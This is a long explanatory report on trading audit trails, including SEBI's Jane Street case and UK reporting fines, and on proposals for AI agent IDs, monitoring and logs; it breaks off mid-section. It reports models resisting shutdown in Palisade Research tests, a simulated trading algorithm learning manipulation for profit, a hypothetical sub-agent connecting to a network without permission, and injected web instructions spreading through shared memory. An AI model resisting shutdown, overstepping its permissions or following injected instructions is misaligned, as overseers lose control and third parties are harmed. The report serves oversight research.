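Little would change for a broker's reporting staff. The order in the example would still produce ten records. The broker would send similar records to a different owner, keep logs of its clock checks for at least three years and continue to pay for its own reporting.

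Most of the industry supports public funding. Legis1 lists SIFMA, FINRA, Citadel, Nasdaq, Cboe and the exchange MEMX among its supporters. SIFMA's *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* blames the present structure for closed decision-making and large cost overruns. SIFMA welcomed the November proposal, according to Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). It has suggested that the existing FINRA subsidiary could keep operating the database, which would avoid another change of contractor. Nasdaq and Cboe want a guarantee that all exchanges would have equal access to the data, which they need to police their own markets.

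Taxpayers would not bear the whole cost of public funding, because US law requires the SEC to recover its budget from the exchanges through a fee on sales of securities, which the exchanges and brokers generally pass on to sellers. The main difference is that Congress would approve the amount each year, and the SEC would have to weigh the CAT against its other spending. Randall reports that the SEC aims to cut operating costs by more than $100 million a year. If the cut is measured from the first 2025 budget, the exchanges have already made most of it. If it is measured from the 2026 budget, it would leave less than $56 million a year, about what the SEC expected in 2016 for a tenth of the volume.

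Annual funding also brings a political risk. Lawmakers who wanted to stop the CAT in 2025 had to add a prohibition to a spending bill. Under the proposal, they could have much the same effect by giving the SEC too little money to run it. The proposal also would not answer the objection to government surveillance, because the records would move from a company owned by exchanges to the government. The American Securities Association still welcomed it.

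The public can comment until 25 January 2027, and the SEC has not said when it will decide. Until it adopts a final rule, Rule 613 stays in force and brokers must keep reporting to the CAT by 8 a.m. each trading day.

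## What the trading records caught, missed and got wrong

Regulators use order records to reconstruct events, detect unreported misconduct, and deter traders who know their orders could be traced. The SEC lists cross-market surveillance, investigations, enforcement and reconstruction among the uses of US audit trails. The evidence that such records help is strong for reconstruction, mixed for detection and thin for deterrence.

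A case from India is relevant to what the trading records caught, what they missed and what they got wrong. In July 2025 SEBI, the Indian markets regulator, accused Jane Street, a US firm that trades with its own money, of manipulating an index of bank shares. Jane Street denies it, and no tribunal has ruled on the accusation.

### One day's trading in Bank Nifty

The Bank Nifty index follows 12 Indian bank shares, and traders can buy and sell options on it. A call option gains value when the index rises, and a put option gains when it falls. On days when a set of options expired, trading in them far exceeded trading in the shares. On 17 January 2024, options turnover, converted into the equivalent amount of shares, was 353 times the turnover in the 12 shares. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options, while only 4,675 traded all three of the largest bank shares. These figures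 come from SEBI's interim order, which the National Stock Exchange of India sent to its members as *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025).

A small market therefore set the price for a much larger one, and SEBI alleges that Jane Street exploited this. Between 9:15 and 11:47 a.m., the firm bought ₹43.7 billion of bank shares and futures, which supported the index. Meanwhile, it bought puts and sold calls, together a ₹321 billion bet that the index would fall. From 11:49 it sold nearly all the shares and futures, the index dropped, and its options position gained value. Jane Street made about ₹7.3 billion on Bank Nifty options that day.

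To find this pattern, SEBI had to combine records from several of the group's companies and from the markets in shares, futures and options. Indian rules prevent foreign investors from buying and selling shares within a day, so the group's Indian company traded the shares, while its foreign companies took large positions in futures and options. Someone with only the share records would have seen a large trader that kept losing money.

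Each company had its own tax number. SEBI first connected them through the domain they had given when opening their accounts, janestreet.com, then confirmed the connection from financial statements and US filings. This worked because Jane Street had not tried to hide the link. A group that used unrelated names and domains would have been harder to find. The US large trader number addresses this problem by making the parent company register.

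### Measuring the push on prices

SEBI tried to measure how much Jane Street had moved prices by comparing the price of each of its trades with the last traded price, the price of the trade just before it. If a share last traded at ₹100 and Jane Street paid ₹100.10, the trade scored +0.10. SEBI added up these scores and attributed the rest of the price change to other traders.

In ICICI Bank shares, for example, Jane Street made 34,673 purchases that morning. About 73% were at the last traded price, 22% above it and 5% below. Jane Street's scores added up to +₹1,652.85. The share price fell by ₹6.45, so SEBI attributed −₹1,659.30 to all other traders.

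These totals are weaker evidence than they look. The lowest price that sellers will accept is normally a little above the highest price that buyers will pay. Suppose these prices are ₹100.10 and ₹100.00, and one buyer keeps paying the higher price while other people keep selling at the lower one. After 1,000 purchases alternating with 1,000 sales, the buyer's total is +₹100 and everybody else's is −₹100, yet the price has not moved. For the index as a whole, SEBI's method gives Jane Street a contribution of +49,048 points, more than the entire value of the index that day. The scores suggest that Jane Street bought insistently, but they can't show where prices would have been without it.

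Other parts of the reconstruction are more persuasive. Jane Street accounted for roughly 15% to 25% of the value traded in all but one of the bank shares it bought. In the first eight minutes of the day, it bought ₹5.7 billion of shares and futures in six large banks, and the index rose by more than 600 points. SEBI found the same sequence of buying and reversal on 15 days. Jane Street lost about ₹2 billion on the shares and futures on those days, which is hard to explain unless the purchases served some other purpose.

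To choose the days, SEBI ranked them by Jane Street's profit on Bank Nifty options, took the top 30 and looked among those for expiry days with suspicious trading. This finds candidates quickly, and SEBI stresses that profit is no proof of wrongdoing, but it selects days on which the options bet succeeded. To judge how unusual the pattern was, an analyst would also need the days on which Jane Street bought heavily in the morning and then lost money. SEBI has left the firm's other trading days for later investigation.

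### Research that depends on identifiers

Identifiers are also useful for studying whole markets. SEBI research from September 2024 found that 93% of more than 10 million individual derivatives traders had lost money over three financial years. The analysts had to add up each person's gains and losses, which they could not have done from prices and volumes alone. Eight days later, SEBI announced measures against excessive trading in index options on expiry days.

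Labels for algorithms would let researchers test whether programs behave differently from people. Kirilenko and colleagues had no such labels when they studied the flash crash, and they classified accounts as High Frequency Traders only if they ended the day holding little. A fast program that built up a large position would have been put in another category, so the study describes one style of trading, not high-frequency programs in general.

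If each order carried a label, as Germany has required since 2014, a researcher could first identify the programs and then see which of them stopped buying in a crash. The result would still depend on honest labelling, and it would show what the programs did but not the strategy behind it.

### Twenty-two months to an order

SEBI identified 21 days of suspected manipulation, 18 involving Bank Nifty and three involving Nifty 50, a broader index. The first of these days was almost two years before SEBI's order.

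| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 August 2023 | First of the 21 days |
| 17 January 2024 | The most profitable of them |
| April 2024 | Press reports of a US lawsuit lead SEBI to look at Jane Street's trading |
| 10 July 2024 | Last of the 18 Bank Nifty days |
| 23 July 2024 | SEBI asks the National Stock Exchange to examine the trading |
| 13 November 2024 | The exchange submits its report |
| December 2024 | SEBI notices unusual volatility on expiry days and forms a team |
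| 4 February 2025 | The team reaches a preliminary view that Jane Street broke the rules |
| 6 February 2025 | The exchange sends Jane Street a caution letter |
| May 2025 | Three more suspected days |
| 3 July 2025 | SEBI issues its interim order |

SEBI began its inquiry after reading press reports about the US lawsuit, not after an alert from its own systems. In that lawsuit, Jane Street had accused others of using its secret trading strategies for Indian options without permission. The Sarao case had also depended on an outsider's tip.

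The exchange had recorded the trades as they happened, so missing data cannot explain much of this delay. SEBI asked the exchange to examine them only after all 18 Bank Nifty days had passed. It lacked a search that added up one group's exposure across shares, futures and options. In the options market alone, Jane Street's size would not have stood out on 17 January, because its ₹321 billion position equalled only about 0.3% of the day's turnover. Once SEBI formed a team to look at combined positions, it reached a preliminary view in about two months.

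### Jane Street's defence

Jane Street mainly argues that it did not move the market. Its lawyer, Darius Khambata, told the Securities Appellate Tribunal, which hears appeals against SEBI, that bank shares had risen when the firm sold, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). The events of 17 January offer this some support. The index opened more than 3% below its previous close, which media reports attributed to disappointing results at HDFC Bank. A trader who expected bank shares to keep falling would also have made money on put options that day, but that expectation would not explain why Jane Street bought so many bank shares in the morning.

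The firm also relies on two earlier official reports. *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* (Kochuveedan, 2026) reports that it told the tribunal that, in late 2024, surveillance staff at the exchange and at SEBI had found no evidence of manipulation. Both reports covered January 2023 to April 2024, a period that includes 12 of SEBI's 18 Bank Nifty days. If Jane Street describes the reports correctly, officials examined much of the same trading within a few months and reached opposite conclusions. The later team may have analysed it better, but complete records evidently did not settle whether the trading was manipulative.

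In the appeal, Jane Street is seeking access to SEBI's order logs, with the times, prices, quantities and counterparties. SEBI told the tribunal that the request was for an "absurd" amount of data (VCCircle, *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data*, 2026) and that the firm had enough material to explain its trading (Business Standard, *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*, 2026). It also said it had removed the counterparties' details because it did not allege collusion with them. Jane Street has a reasonable case for some of the data, because an outsider checking SEBI's price scores would need the trades that other people made between the firm's own, though not their names.

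In September 2025 the tribunal told SEBI to explain why it could not give Jane Street more documents, and to pause its hearings with the firm until November, Asianet Newsable reported. After further arguments, the tribunal reserved its decision on 21 October 2026, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026). That decision will determine which records the firm can see. SEBI says its investigation is still under way. Jane Street deposited the alleged gains, ₹48.4 billion or about $554 million, on 14 July 2025, according to the Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2025). SEBI then lifted its trading ban, but the firm had not resumed trading in India by October 2026.

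Courts may also question the trading data itself. In September 2026 India's Supreme Court sent another SEBI fraud case, against the company Vedanta, back to the tribunal. The court cited discrepancies in the data and contradictions in the investigation, Business Standard reported.

### Hundreds of millions of faulty reports

The UK's experience suggests that such doubts can be justified. Investment firms there must report each trade to the FCA, much as EU firms do to their own regulators. In March 2019 the FCA fined UBS and Goldman Sachs, within ten days of each other, for reporting errors that had lasted almost a decade (Mishcon de Reya, *FCA fines UBS and Goldman Sachs £27.6m and £34.3m respectively*, 2019). It fined two much smaller brokers in 2025.

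| Firm and year of fine | Faulty or missing reports | Fine | Fine per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS, 2019 | 135.8 million | £27.6 million | 20p |
| Goldman Sachs International, 2019 | 220.2 million | £34.3 million | 16p |
| Infinox, 2025 | 46,053 | £99,200 | £2.15 |
| Sigma Broking, 2025 | 924,584 | £1,087,300 | £1.18 |

According to Brearley's *FCA fines UBS £28m for reporting failures*, UBS gave incomplete or inaccurate information about 86.7 million trades and reported another 49.1 million unnecessarily. These extra reports can make a firm appear more active than it was. Goldman Sachs failed to report 9.5 million trades, according to Business Standard. An investigator can sometimes correct a wrong entry but may never learn of a trade that went unreported.

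The FCA blamed similar weaknesses at both banks, which had managed changes to their systems poorly, kept faulty reference data and failed to test whether their reports were accurate and complete. Financial Reporter's *FCA fines Goldman Sachs International £34.3m* says Goldman's faulty reference data concerned its counterparties.

An error in reference data can go unnoticed for years. If a bank's files give client X the identifier of client Y, every report of X's trades contains a real identifier in the correct format and passes an automatic check. The trades settle and X receives its shares, so nobody complains. The bank would find the mistake only by comparing its reports with its own records of who had traded, the kind of test that both banks had neglected.

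Sigma's mistake was even less likely to stand out in its own data. The firm had set up its reporting system incorrectly, and close to 100% of its reports from December 2018 to December 2023 were wrong, according to FX News Group's *FCA imposes £1M fine on Sigma Broking for transaction reporting failures*. The data therefore showed no sudden change and contained almost no correct reports for comparison. The FCA's surveillance systems identified discrepancies in May 2023, more than four years after the errors began, according to The Payments Association's *FCA fines brokerage firm for transaction reporting failures*.

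Missing reports are easier to find when two firms must report the same event, as the US Consolidated Audit Trail requires. Infinox's missing reports concerned contracts for difference, which pay out according to the change in a share's price. When a broker sells these to clients who have no duty to report, no second report exists. According to CMS's *FCA* (2026), Infinox learned of the gap from an outside review but did not tell the FCA, which found it independently. This is modest evidence that the regulator's checks can find missing data as well as faulty data.

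The FCA said that Infinox's failure meant market abuse "could have flown under the radar", but the fines don't establish how much misconduct the faulty reports concealed. An earlier case against Sigma comes closer to showing this. The FCA fined the firm in 2022 for failing both to report 56,000 trades and to identify 97 suspicious ones between 2014 and 2016.

Firms must usually correct past reports once they discover an error. From April 2028 the UK will require them to go back three years instead of five. This change, set out in the FCA's *PS26/15*, is part of a package that the FCA expects to save firms over £100 million a year. The shorter period will leave investigators with more uncorrected reports. If the faulty reports in a case like Goldman's were spread evenly over its nine years and five months, going back five years would correct about half of them, and going back three years about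 a third.

### Knowing who acted and knowing why

Accurate and complete records can identify a trader without showing that the trader broke the law. US law on market manipulation generally requires both a manipulative act and intent. A large purchase that raises the price may be an attempt to mislead the market or an ordinary investment by someone in a hurry.

SEBI inferred Jane Street's intent from its trades. It argued that the share and futures purchases had "little or no economic rationale" on their own, since the firm bought aggressively, sold on the same day and lost money on these trades overall. Such a loss is not suspicious in itself, because traders often hold one position to offset losses on another. But on 17 January the firm's bet on a fall was more than seven times as large as its purchases, so the purchases offset only a small part of it.

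Such an inference assumes that a person planned the sequence. Gabriel Rauterberg, a law professor at the University of Michigan, and his colleagues Michael Barr, Megan Shearer and Michael Wellman tested whether a program could arrive at such a sequence without being told to. *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* (Rauterberg, 2025) describes their simulated market, where a learning algorithm traded with other programs, some of which had their own reasons to buy or sell. The algorithm also held a contract whose value depended on a benchmark, the volume-weighted average price of the market's trades.

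A simple example shows why this arrangement rewards manipulation. Suppose other traders exchange 900 shares at $10 and the algorithm buys 100 at $10.50. The weighted average is then:

(900 × $10 + 100 × $10.50) ÷ 1,000 = $10.05

If the shares are worth $10, the algorithm has overpaid by $50. But if its contract pays the benchmark price on 10,000 shares, the extra five cents brings in $500, for a net gain of $450.

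The researchers rewarded the algorithm only for profit and did not instruct it to affect the benchmark. They trained versions with two methods, one that chose from a fixed set of actions and one that chose from a continuous range. Both learned to trade heavily at a loss because the contract earned more than the trades cost. Rauterberg thinks a human who did this deliberately would plausibly have committed manipulation.

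The simulation shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens in real markets. The researchers supplied the benchmark contract that made manipulation profitable, and no exchange surveillance staff monitored the algorithm. The researchers used a simulation partly because real market data do not show the strategy behind a trade.

The other traders in the simulated market gained overall, because the algorithm kept giving them good prices. People outside the market who held contracts tied to the benchmark lost. The traders closest to the manipulation therefore had little reason to report it, which is a problem for regulators who depend on tips.

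The pattern closely resembles the one SEBI alleged, in which a small loss in one market accompanied a large gain on contracts linked to its price. A program that had learned this sequence could leave the same order records as one that a person had designed to carry it out. An algorithm tag would help investigators find the program, but investigators would still need to know what goal its developers had set, what the developers saw in testing and whether they ignored warnings.

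The law may treat the two cases differently. One Indian rule that SEBI cites covers "knowingly" creating a misleading appearance of trading. Another covers any act "amounting to manipulation of the price", without the word "knowingly". But India's Supreme Court has described manipulation as a deliberate attempt to interfere with the market, so it is unclear whether the second rule would apply to a firm that had asked its program only to make money.

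The FAIRR Act, a bill that US Senator Mark Warner introduced in December 2023, would have removed the need to prove intent when someone used AI. The user would have been liable for the AI's violations unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. Rauterberg compares this to a negligence standard and favours lower penalties in return for a lighter burden of proof. Under such a rule, a firm's records of testing and monitoring would matter more than they do now, because they would show what precautions it had taken. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

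### Whether traceability deters

Deterrence is the hardest of the three purposes to assess. If a trader decides not to manipulate a price, there are no suspicious orders to count. Researchers would have to compare similar markets before and after one of them introduced identifiers, and then separate the effect of the identifiers from the effects of changes in penalties or trading volumes.

Individual cases offer little evidence that being traceable deters manipulation. In February 2025 the exchange warned Jane Street to avoid large positions and certain trading patterns. SEBI alleges that in May the firm nevertheless bought heavily near the close on three days to raise the closing value of the Nifty 50 index, which determined what its options paid. Jane Street made ₹3.7 billion on those days. If SEBI is right, the firm carried on even though it knew the exchange was watching. It may have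 believed its trading was lawful, in which case being traceable gave it no reason to stop.

Sigma's errors also continued for more than a year after its first fine. They came from a faulty system that the firm had failed to fix, and the threat of punishment does little to stop mistakes that nobody has noticed.

In September 2026 SEBI acted against two related Indian entities over a scheme that the press compared with Jane Street's. According to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026), the entities had allegedly used alternating futures trades to distort prices and profit from options on smaller, less liquid shares. The case could mean that the action against Jane Street had not deterred others, or that SEBI had become better at detecting such schemes.

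## Proposals for agent IDs and activity logs, 2017 to 2026

By 2017, before the AI agents now in use existed, some researchers were treating autonomous trading programs as a test case for regulating autonomous agents in general. They expected the programs to take more initiative as they became more competent, and argued that this would require clearer legal and ethical boundaries and better enforcement. Detailed proposals for identifying agents and logging their activity began to appear in 2024.

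### How the analogy spread

Jonathan Zittrain, faculty director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, brought the comparison to general readers in "We Need to Control AI Agents Now", a July 2024 essay in *The Atlantic* that opens with the flash crash of 2010. *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), a podcast about the essay from that October, covers how agents differ from other AI tools. The Berkman Klein Center (2024) quotes Zittrain's description of agents as "dials" that run from 0 to 11, with higher settings for more agentic systems. On this view, a law that made agents register would have to set how agentic a system must be before it is covered.

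The law and economics professor Gillian Hadfield warned in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents* (2024) that such agents could cause economic havoc. An agent that books the wrong flight mostly harms its own user, who will trust it less next time. The greater danger, according to Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, is that millions of different agents, each working as intended, could together cause something like a flash crash outside finance. An ID that singles out a faulty agent would then be of little use, because no agent would be faulty. Investigators would need to combine many agents' records, as they did with traders' records after the 2010 flash crash.

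In the online essay *The Blueprint Already Exists*, ssavitt argues that overseeing AI agents and overseeing algorithmic trading are structurally identical problems, and that financial regulation already supplies the design. Just as brokers keep records to show that they sought the best price, operators would record what an agent saw, its instructions and the alternatives open to it, and store these records in a form that nobody could alter. The equivalent of market surveillance would be a search for agents that behave unusually. The essay also proposes a gate that blocks any action without a valid authorisation, modelled on the clearing house, which stands between buyer and seller as the counterparty to both.

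The comparison between the gate and a clearing house is weak, because a clearing house mainly protects each side of a trade if the other fails to pay. The checks that US brokers must run before sending an order are a closer model. ssavitt also requires that investigators be able to rerun an agent on the same inputs and get the same result, which is hard once an operator has replaced the model. The essay is partly a business pitch for such a gate, and its statement that nobody had yet translated the financial rules overlooks work from 2024.

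### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, proposes a scheme for learning where, why, how and by whom agents are used. It focuses on agents already in use because tests before release cannot show how users will later modify an agent or which tools they will connect to it. The scheme would also cover agents that a bank or a cloud company builds only for its own use.

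| Measure | What it involves | Who has the information | When it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | A mark on an agent's output, with or without further details | The other party, the service the agent uses, and sometimes a regulator | During an interaction and in a later investigation |
| Real-time monitoring | Automatic checks that flag or block an action | The operator and the service | Before or during the harm |
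| Activity log | A record of inputs, outputs, tool use and changes to memory | The operator and the service, each for what it can see | After the harm |

The form of an identifier would depend on the output. An image could carry a watermark, and a request to a website could carry an extra line of text in its header. Operators might attach identifiers only to significant actions, such as purchases, or requests for computing power above a certain amount. The bank, the recipient or both might see the identifier on a payment.

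An identifier could also link to an "agent card" with details of the underlying model, including its test results and past incidents. The card could describe this copy of the model: its goal, its tools and permissions, how long it will run, and whether a person or another agent started it. It might also name the user, the developers and the company supplying the computing power. A bank could then refuse a payment request from an agent that did not meet its security standards.

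Real-time monitoring need not create a lasting record. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter that deletes abusive messages without keeping a copy of the chat. It works best for clear rules, such as a ban on using a certain tool, because the software must respond immediately. It could also track several agents together, for example to look for prices that move together, a possible sign of collusion. If an agent tried to make a very large payment or start a large number of sub-agents, the operator could pause it until the user confirmed the action, much as banks suspend a card when they suspect fraud.

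Activity logs are meant for investigating harm that nobody notices at the time. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that screens job applicants, interviews them, hires some and assesses their work. If the agent is biased, the bias may become apparent only years later, when someone compares hiring across many companies. By then the agent may have stopped and another taken over its memory, so investigators would have to join the two logs. But AI companies were already offering business customers contracts under which the companies kept no logs, though Google's version still kept them for 72 hours, which would be far too short for the hiring case.

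Chan and colleagues suggested limiting both how many records a person could see and how detailed those records were. A researcher might receive statistics about thousands of agents. An investigator could see one user's named records after showing a compelling need, perhaps to an independent adjudicator. They did not propose a central database. They thought it might be desirable to monitor agents that trade in financial markets at least as strictly as human traders.

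### Agents that users run themselves

The scheme is easiest to apply when a company runs agents for its customers. Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home is their own operator, and a fraudster who does this has no reason to add an identifier or keep a log.

Chan and colleagues saw two ways to reach such users. Cloud companies could ask customers who run very large numbers of agents to prove that they had adopted the visibility measures, and online services could turn away agents without identifiers. Neither would reach all of them, because a small group of agents can run on a home computer without a cloud company, and an agent that uses a website the way a human does may never receive a request for its identifier.

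These methods would also give a few companies a lot of power. Chan and colleagues warned that because a handful of cloud providers dominate the market, monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. If useful services admitted only agents from certified operators, users would have to choose among those operators, even if all of them kept excessive logs or none supported the user's language. Many people would then depend on the same few systems, so a single failure could affect them all.

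Chan and colleagues therefore suggested requiring identifiers only for riskier services, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens, or only from businesses above a certain size. Free software could add identifiers to agents that people run at home, and courts could be more lenient toward users who adopted the measures. Trusts answerable to users might decide who could see the data. Chan and colleagues did not call for immediate adoption and preferred to start with research and voluntary standards. Exempting small users would protect the most privacy, but it would also give determined wrongdoers an obvious way to avoid identification.

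### An ID for each instance

*IDs for AI Systems*, by Chan and colleagues, defines an ID as a unique string together with "attributes", meaning any information that could help someone dealing with the agent. The string has one part for the system and another for the instance, which for a chatbot is roughly one chat session. Existing labels are less precise. An access token usually identifies a user or device only at the website that issued it, and several people may share one internet address.

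One of the paper's scenarios comes from Zittrain's essay. A user sets an agent to find recommendations across many websites and stops paying attention to it. The agent malfunctions, fills discussion forums with spam and overloads other services. Each website can block the agent, but it can move on to the next. If the agent carries the same ID everywhere, its operator receives several complaints about one instance and, if it reads them, can shut that instance down.

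An ID could also link to a history of incidents involving one instance, all of one user's agents, or every copy of a model. A history of the instance is the fairest to other users but the easiest to escape, because a user can paste the old instance's instructions into a new one and start with a clean record. A history of the user is harder to escape, but it reveals more about the person, and services might use it to rank customers and unfairly refuse some.

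Certificates could supply information that an agent's history lacks. Chan and colleagues suggest in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that a certificate could cover which tools an agent can use, how much it may do without approval, or whether it deletes confidential information after use. An auditor might also check that nobody has hijacked the agent, though this could require reading its whole interaction history. No auditor can currently guarantee that an agent will never break a safety rule, and a certificate becomes less reliable the longer the agent runs.

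The public also cannot assume that certifiers do their job. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without one, perhaps because dubious sites had more to gain from being certified.

A forged ID could do more harm than a missing one. If a fraudster attached someone else's ID to a spamming agent, investigators might accuse an innocent user who lacked the expertise to show that the system had failed. IDs therefore need cryptographic protection, which later protocols try to provide. Chan and colleagues also warn against relying on an ID as the only evidence.

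### Adoption without a mandate

Users gain little from making their own agents' mistakes easier to trace, so someone else has to give them a reason to use IDs. Chan and colleagues suggested that websites could limit how many requests agents without IDs can send, and let agents with IDs skip the puzzles that keep bots out. Large companies could avoid dealing with unidentified agents, and governments could require IDs for a few activities, such as large payments. For the time being, Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments in which agents without IDs could still use services.

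Their main precedent is HTTPS, the system that encrypts a browser's connection to a website and confirms the site's address. It became normal without a central enforcer, partly because browsers began to warn users about sites that lacked it. But HTTPS benefited its adopters more directly. A shop that used it protected its own customers' card numbers, whereas an agent's ID mainly protects the people the agent deals with.

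Chan and colleagues point out another problem with IDs, which is that they are useless until other parties recognise them, while a tool for undoing an agent's mistakes helps its first user immediately. To encourage the use of IDs, they proposed separate channels where websites could ask agents for an ID and give them faster access than the pages designed for humans. In early 2025 agents still struggled with ordinary web pages, and Chan and colleagues warned that this incentive might not last. Agents have since become much better at using those pages, so they have less need of a special channel.

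Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, conclude that voluntary adoption of agent credentials will not be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle cannot check its credentials beforehand, and some agents will present false ones. Money launderers want counterparties who ask no questions, and many honest businesses will prefer to save the cost of checking. They would eventually require agents to show credentials when taking significant actions in public, and require businesses to verify them. As with a card payment, a shop would learn that the credential was valid but not who was behind it. Investigators could obtain the name by legal process. A lighter version of the requirement would apply only to areas such as finance and healthcare.

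### What developers publish

The 2025 AI Agent Index gives partial evidence of how well voluntary disclosure works. Most of the products it covers published no stable identifier that websites could check, and only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. The survey relied largely on developers' documentation, so some developers may do more than they publish.

Even the best of these measures falls short of what Chan and colleagues proposed. A website can use ChatGPT Agent's signature to identify the product that sent a request, but the signature alone doesn't show which instance of the product sent it or whether that instance has caused trouble elsewhere.

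Published information also goes out of date. Chan and colleagues noted that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card, the document that describes the model's abilities and risks. An ID linked to this card would have pointed to a description of an earlier version.

### How many agents are there?

To give an agent an ID, people must be able to tell where one agent ends and another begins, but instances can split and combine. If a user returns to an earlier point in a chat and continues in two directions, Chan and colleagues count two instances with a common ancestor. If software brings two users' instances together to debate a question, they count the combination as a third instance, because the original two can also continue separately.

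Updates and shared memory complicate the count further. In the proposed format, the system part of the ID changes whenever the operator changes the model. An agent that has managed a shop's stock for six months could therefore get a new ID while keeping the same memory, task and permissions. Conversely, shared memory connects instances that have different IDs. If two instances use the same notes, a malicious instruction that one copies into them from a web page may mislead the other.

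Sub-agents make the problem common. Arbel and colleagues cite the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, which can direct up to 100 of them, but a smaller example is enough to compare the possible labels. A conference organiser asks an agent to book 40 hotel rooms. The agent starts 15 sub-agents on a cheap model to compare hotels. It then starts four more on a more capable model, the same one it uses itself, to book ten rooms each at the chosen hotel. The third booking's confirmation is late, so the agent assumes that sub-agent 18, which was making that booking, has failed. It starts a twentieth sub-agent with a copy of number 18's memory and instructions, which books ten more rooms and brings the total held by the hotel to 50.

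| What the label identifies | Number of labels | What the hotel sees | What it cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 2 | Five bookings from the same model | Whether they came from one customer, since many customers use the model |
| Instance | 21 | Five bookings from five instances | Whether they belong together, unless each label links to the instance that started it |
| Task | 1 | Five bookings for one job | Which sub-agent made the extra booking |
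| Principal | 1 | Five bookings for the organiser | Whether all five were for the conference, since she may have booked other rooms too |

The task label is the most useful one for the hotel, which could notice that one task had produced 50 bookings and ask whether this was right. But somebody has to decide where a task ends. If the same agent later orders the catering, that could be part of the conference task or a new one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al.) leaves open the related question of whether to label groups of actions, since linking every mouse click to an identity is probably impractical.

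An investigator would need more than the task label. Linked instance labels would show that number 20 was a copy of number 18, which explains the mistake. The organiser's identity would show whom to bill, and the operator could keep it private until somebody had a legal reason to ask for it. The number of instance labels can grow quickly. If each of the 20 sub-agents started 20 more, there would be 421 instances to label, including the original.

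The links also depend on cooperation. In another scenario in *IDs for AI Systems*, a fraudster's agent starts sub-agents at several operators and has each make scam calls. The telephone company stores each caller's ID with the call record, and the police follow the links back to the original agent. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the fraudster could choose operators that issue no IDs, and that the police could sometimes trace the calls without IDs, through internet addresses, though more slowly.

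### A company for every swarm

Legal scholars face the counting problem when they ask whom to hold liable. Arbel and colleagues imagine a householder who asks an agent to speed up their home internet. The agent starts 17 copies of itself and brings in models from other companies, and one of them connects the house to a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody claims the one that approved the connection.

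The paper distinguishes "thin" identification, which ties an AI's action to a human who can answer for it, from "thick" identification, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals. Thick identification would let the law penalise the AI itself, for instance by taking away money it needs. Trading regulators have needed only the thin kind. The mark used in Germany singles out an algorithm, but any fine goes to the firm.

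Arbel and colleagues also want thick identification, because even a careful owner may not be able to foresee or monitor what an agent does. They use identical twins, Anna and Betty, to illustrate the difficulty of deciding what counts as one agent. If Anna always takes the blame for Betty's misdeeds and Betty does not care about her, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as either of them succeeds, the law has to punish both. Similarly, whether 17 copies of an AI system count as one agent or 17 would depend on whether they share a goal.

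Nobody can yet read an AI system's goals directly, and its behaviour is an uncertain guide to them. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which several models that already resisted shutdown resisted more often when told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models' concern extends to their copies. The result is suggestive, but it also shows how much a model's apparent idea of itself can depend on the wording of a prompt.

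The proposed solution is an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. A public registry would list its owners and the cryptographic keys that prove an action is the company's. The AI in charge could give each sub-agent a token with limited powers, such as permission to spend up to $100. The law would treat whatever a sub-agent did with a valid token as the company's act, so there would be no need to count the copies involved.

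In the hotel case, the organiser's A-corp would owe the hotel for all 50 rooms, and the tokens would show which sub-agent had made each booking. But the tokens might not have prevented the mistake. If each one allowed ten rooms, sub-agent 20 would have stayed within its limit. Only a limit of 40 rooms on the whole task would have stopped it. EU trading firms check a similar running total for a split order.

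The thin half of the proposal uses existing tools, since states already register companies and websites already check cryptographic keys. The thick half depends on the AI systems in charge of an A-corp sharing power only with others that have the same goals. Arbel and colleagues expect this to happen because an A-corp whose members had conflicting goals would waste its money and fail. Yet ordinary companies can survive for decades with managers and staff who want different things, and a badly run A-corp could injure many people before it went bankrupt.

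Limited liability adds to that risk. If the organiser had put €1,000 into her A-corp and the ten extra rooms cost the hotel €3,000, the hotel might recover only a third of its loss. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already make owners pay personally when they leave a company with too little money, and that lawmakers could remove the limit if it proved to protect owners too well.

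## How an agent proves who it acts for, 2025 to 2026

The research proposals left most of the engineering to standards bodies. Much of that work now takes place at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, a working document that expires after six months unless somebody renews it. A draft that a working group has adopted has more support than an individual's, but neither is a standard.

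For example, a traveller asks an agent to book one seat to Lisbon for under €300. The agent's operator uses the web address agents.example, and the airline sells the seat for €280. To deal with the agent safely, the airline needs a signature showing which operator sent the request, a token stating what the traveller allowed, a way to look up the operator's key, and a record of the result.

### Signing the request

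Websites have usually recognised automated visitors by their internet address or by the "User-Agent" line, in which a program gives its own name. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, point out that anyone can copy the User-Agent line, and that an address on a cloud platform may reveal little about who is renting it. Their draft, which the IETF's Web Bot Auth working group has adopted, uses a digital signature instead. The operator creates the signature with a key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

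A signed request carries three extra lines, called headers:

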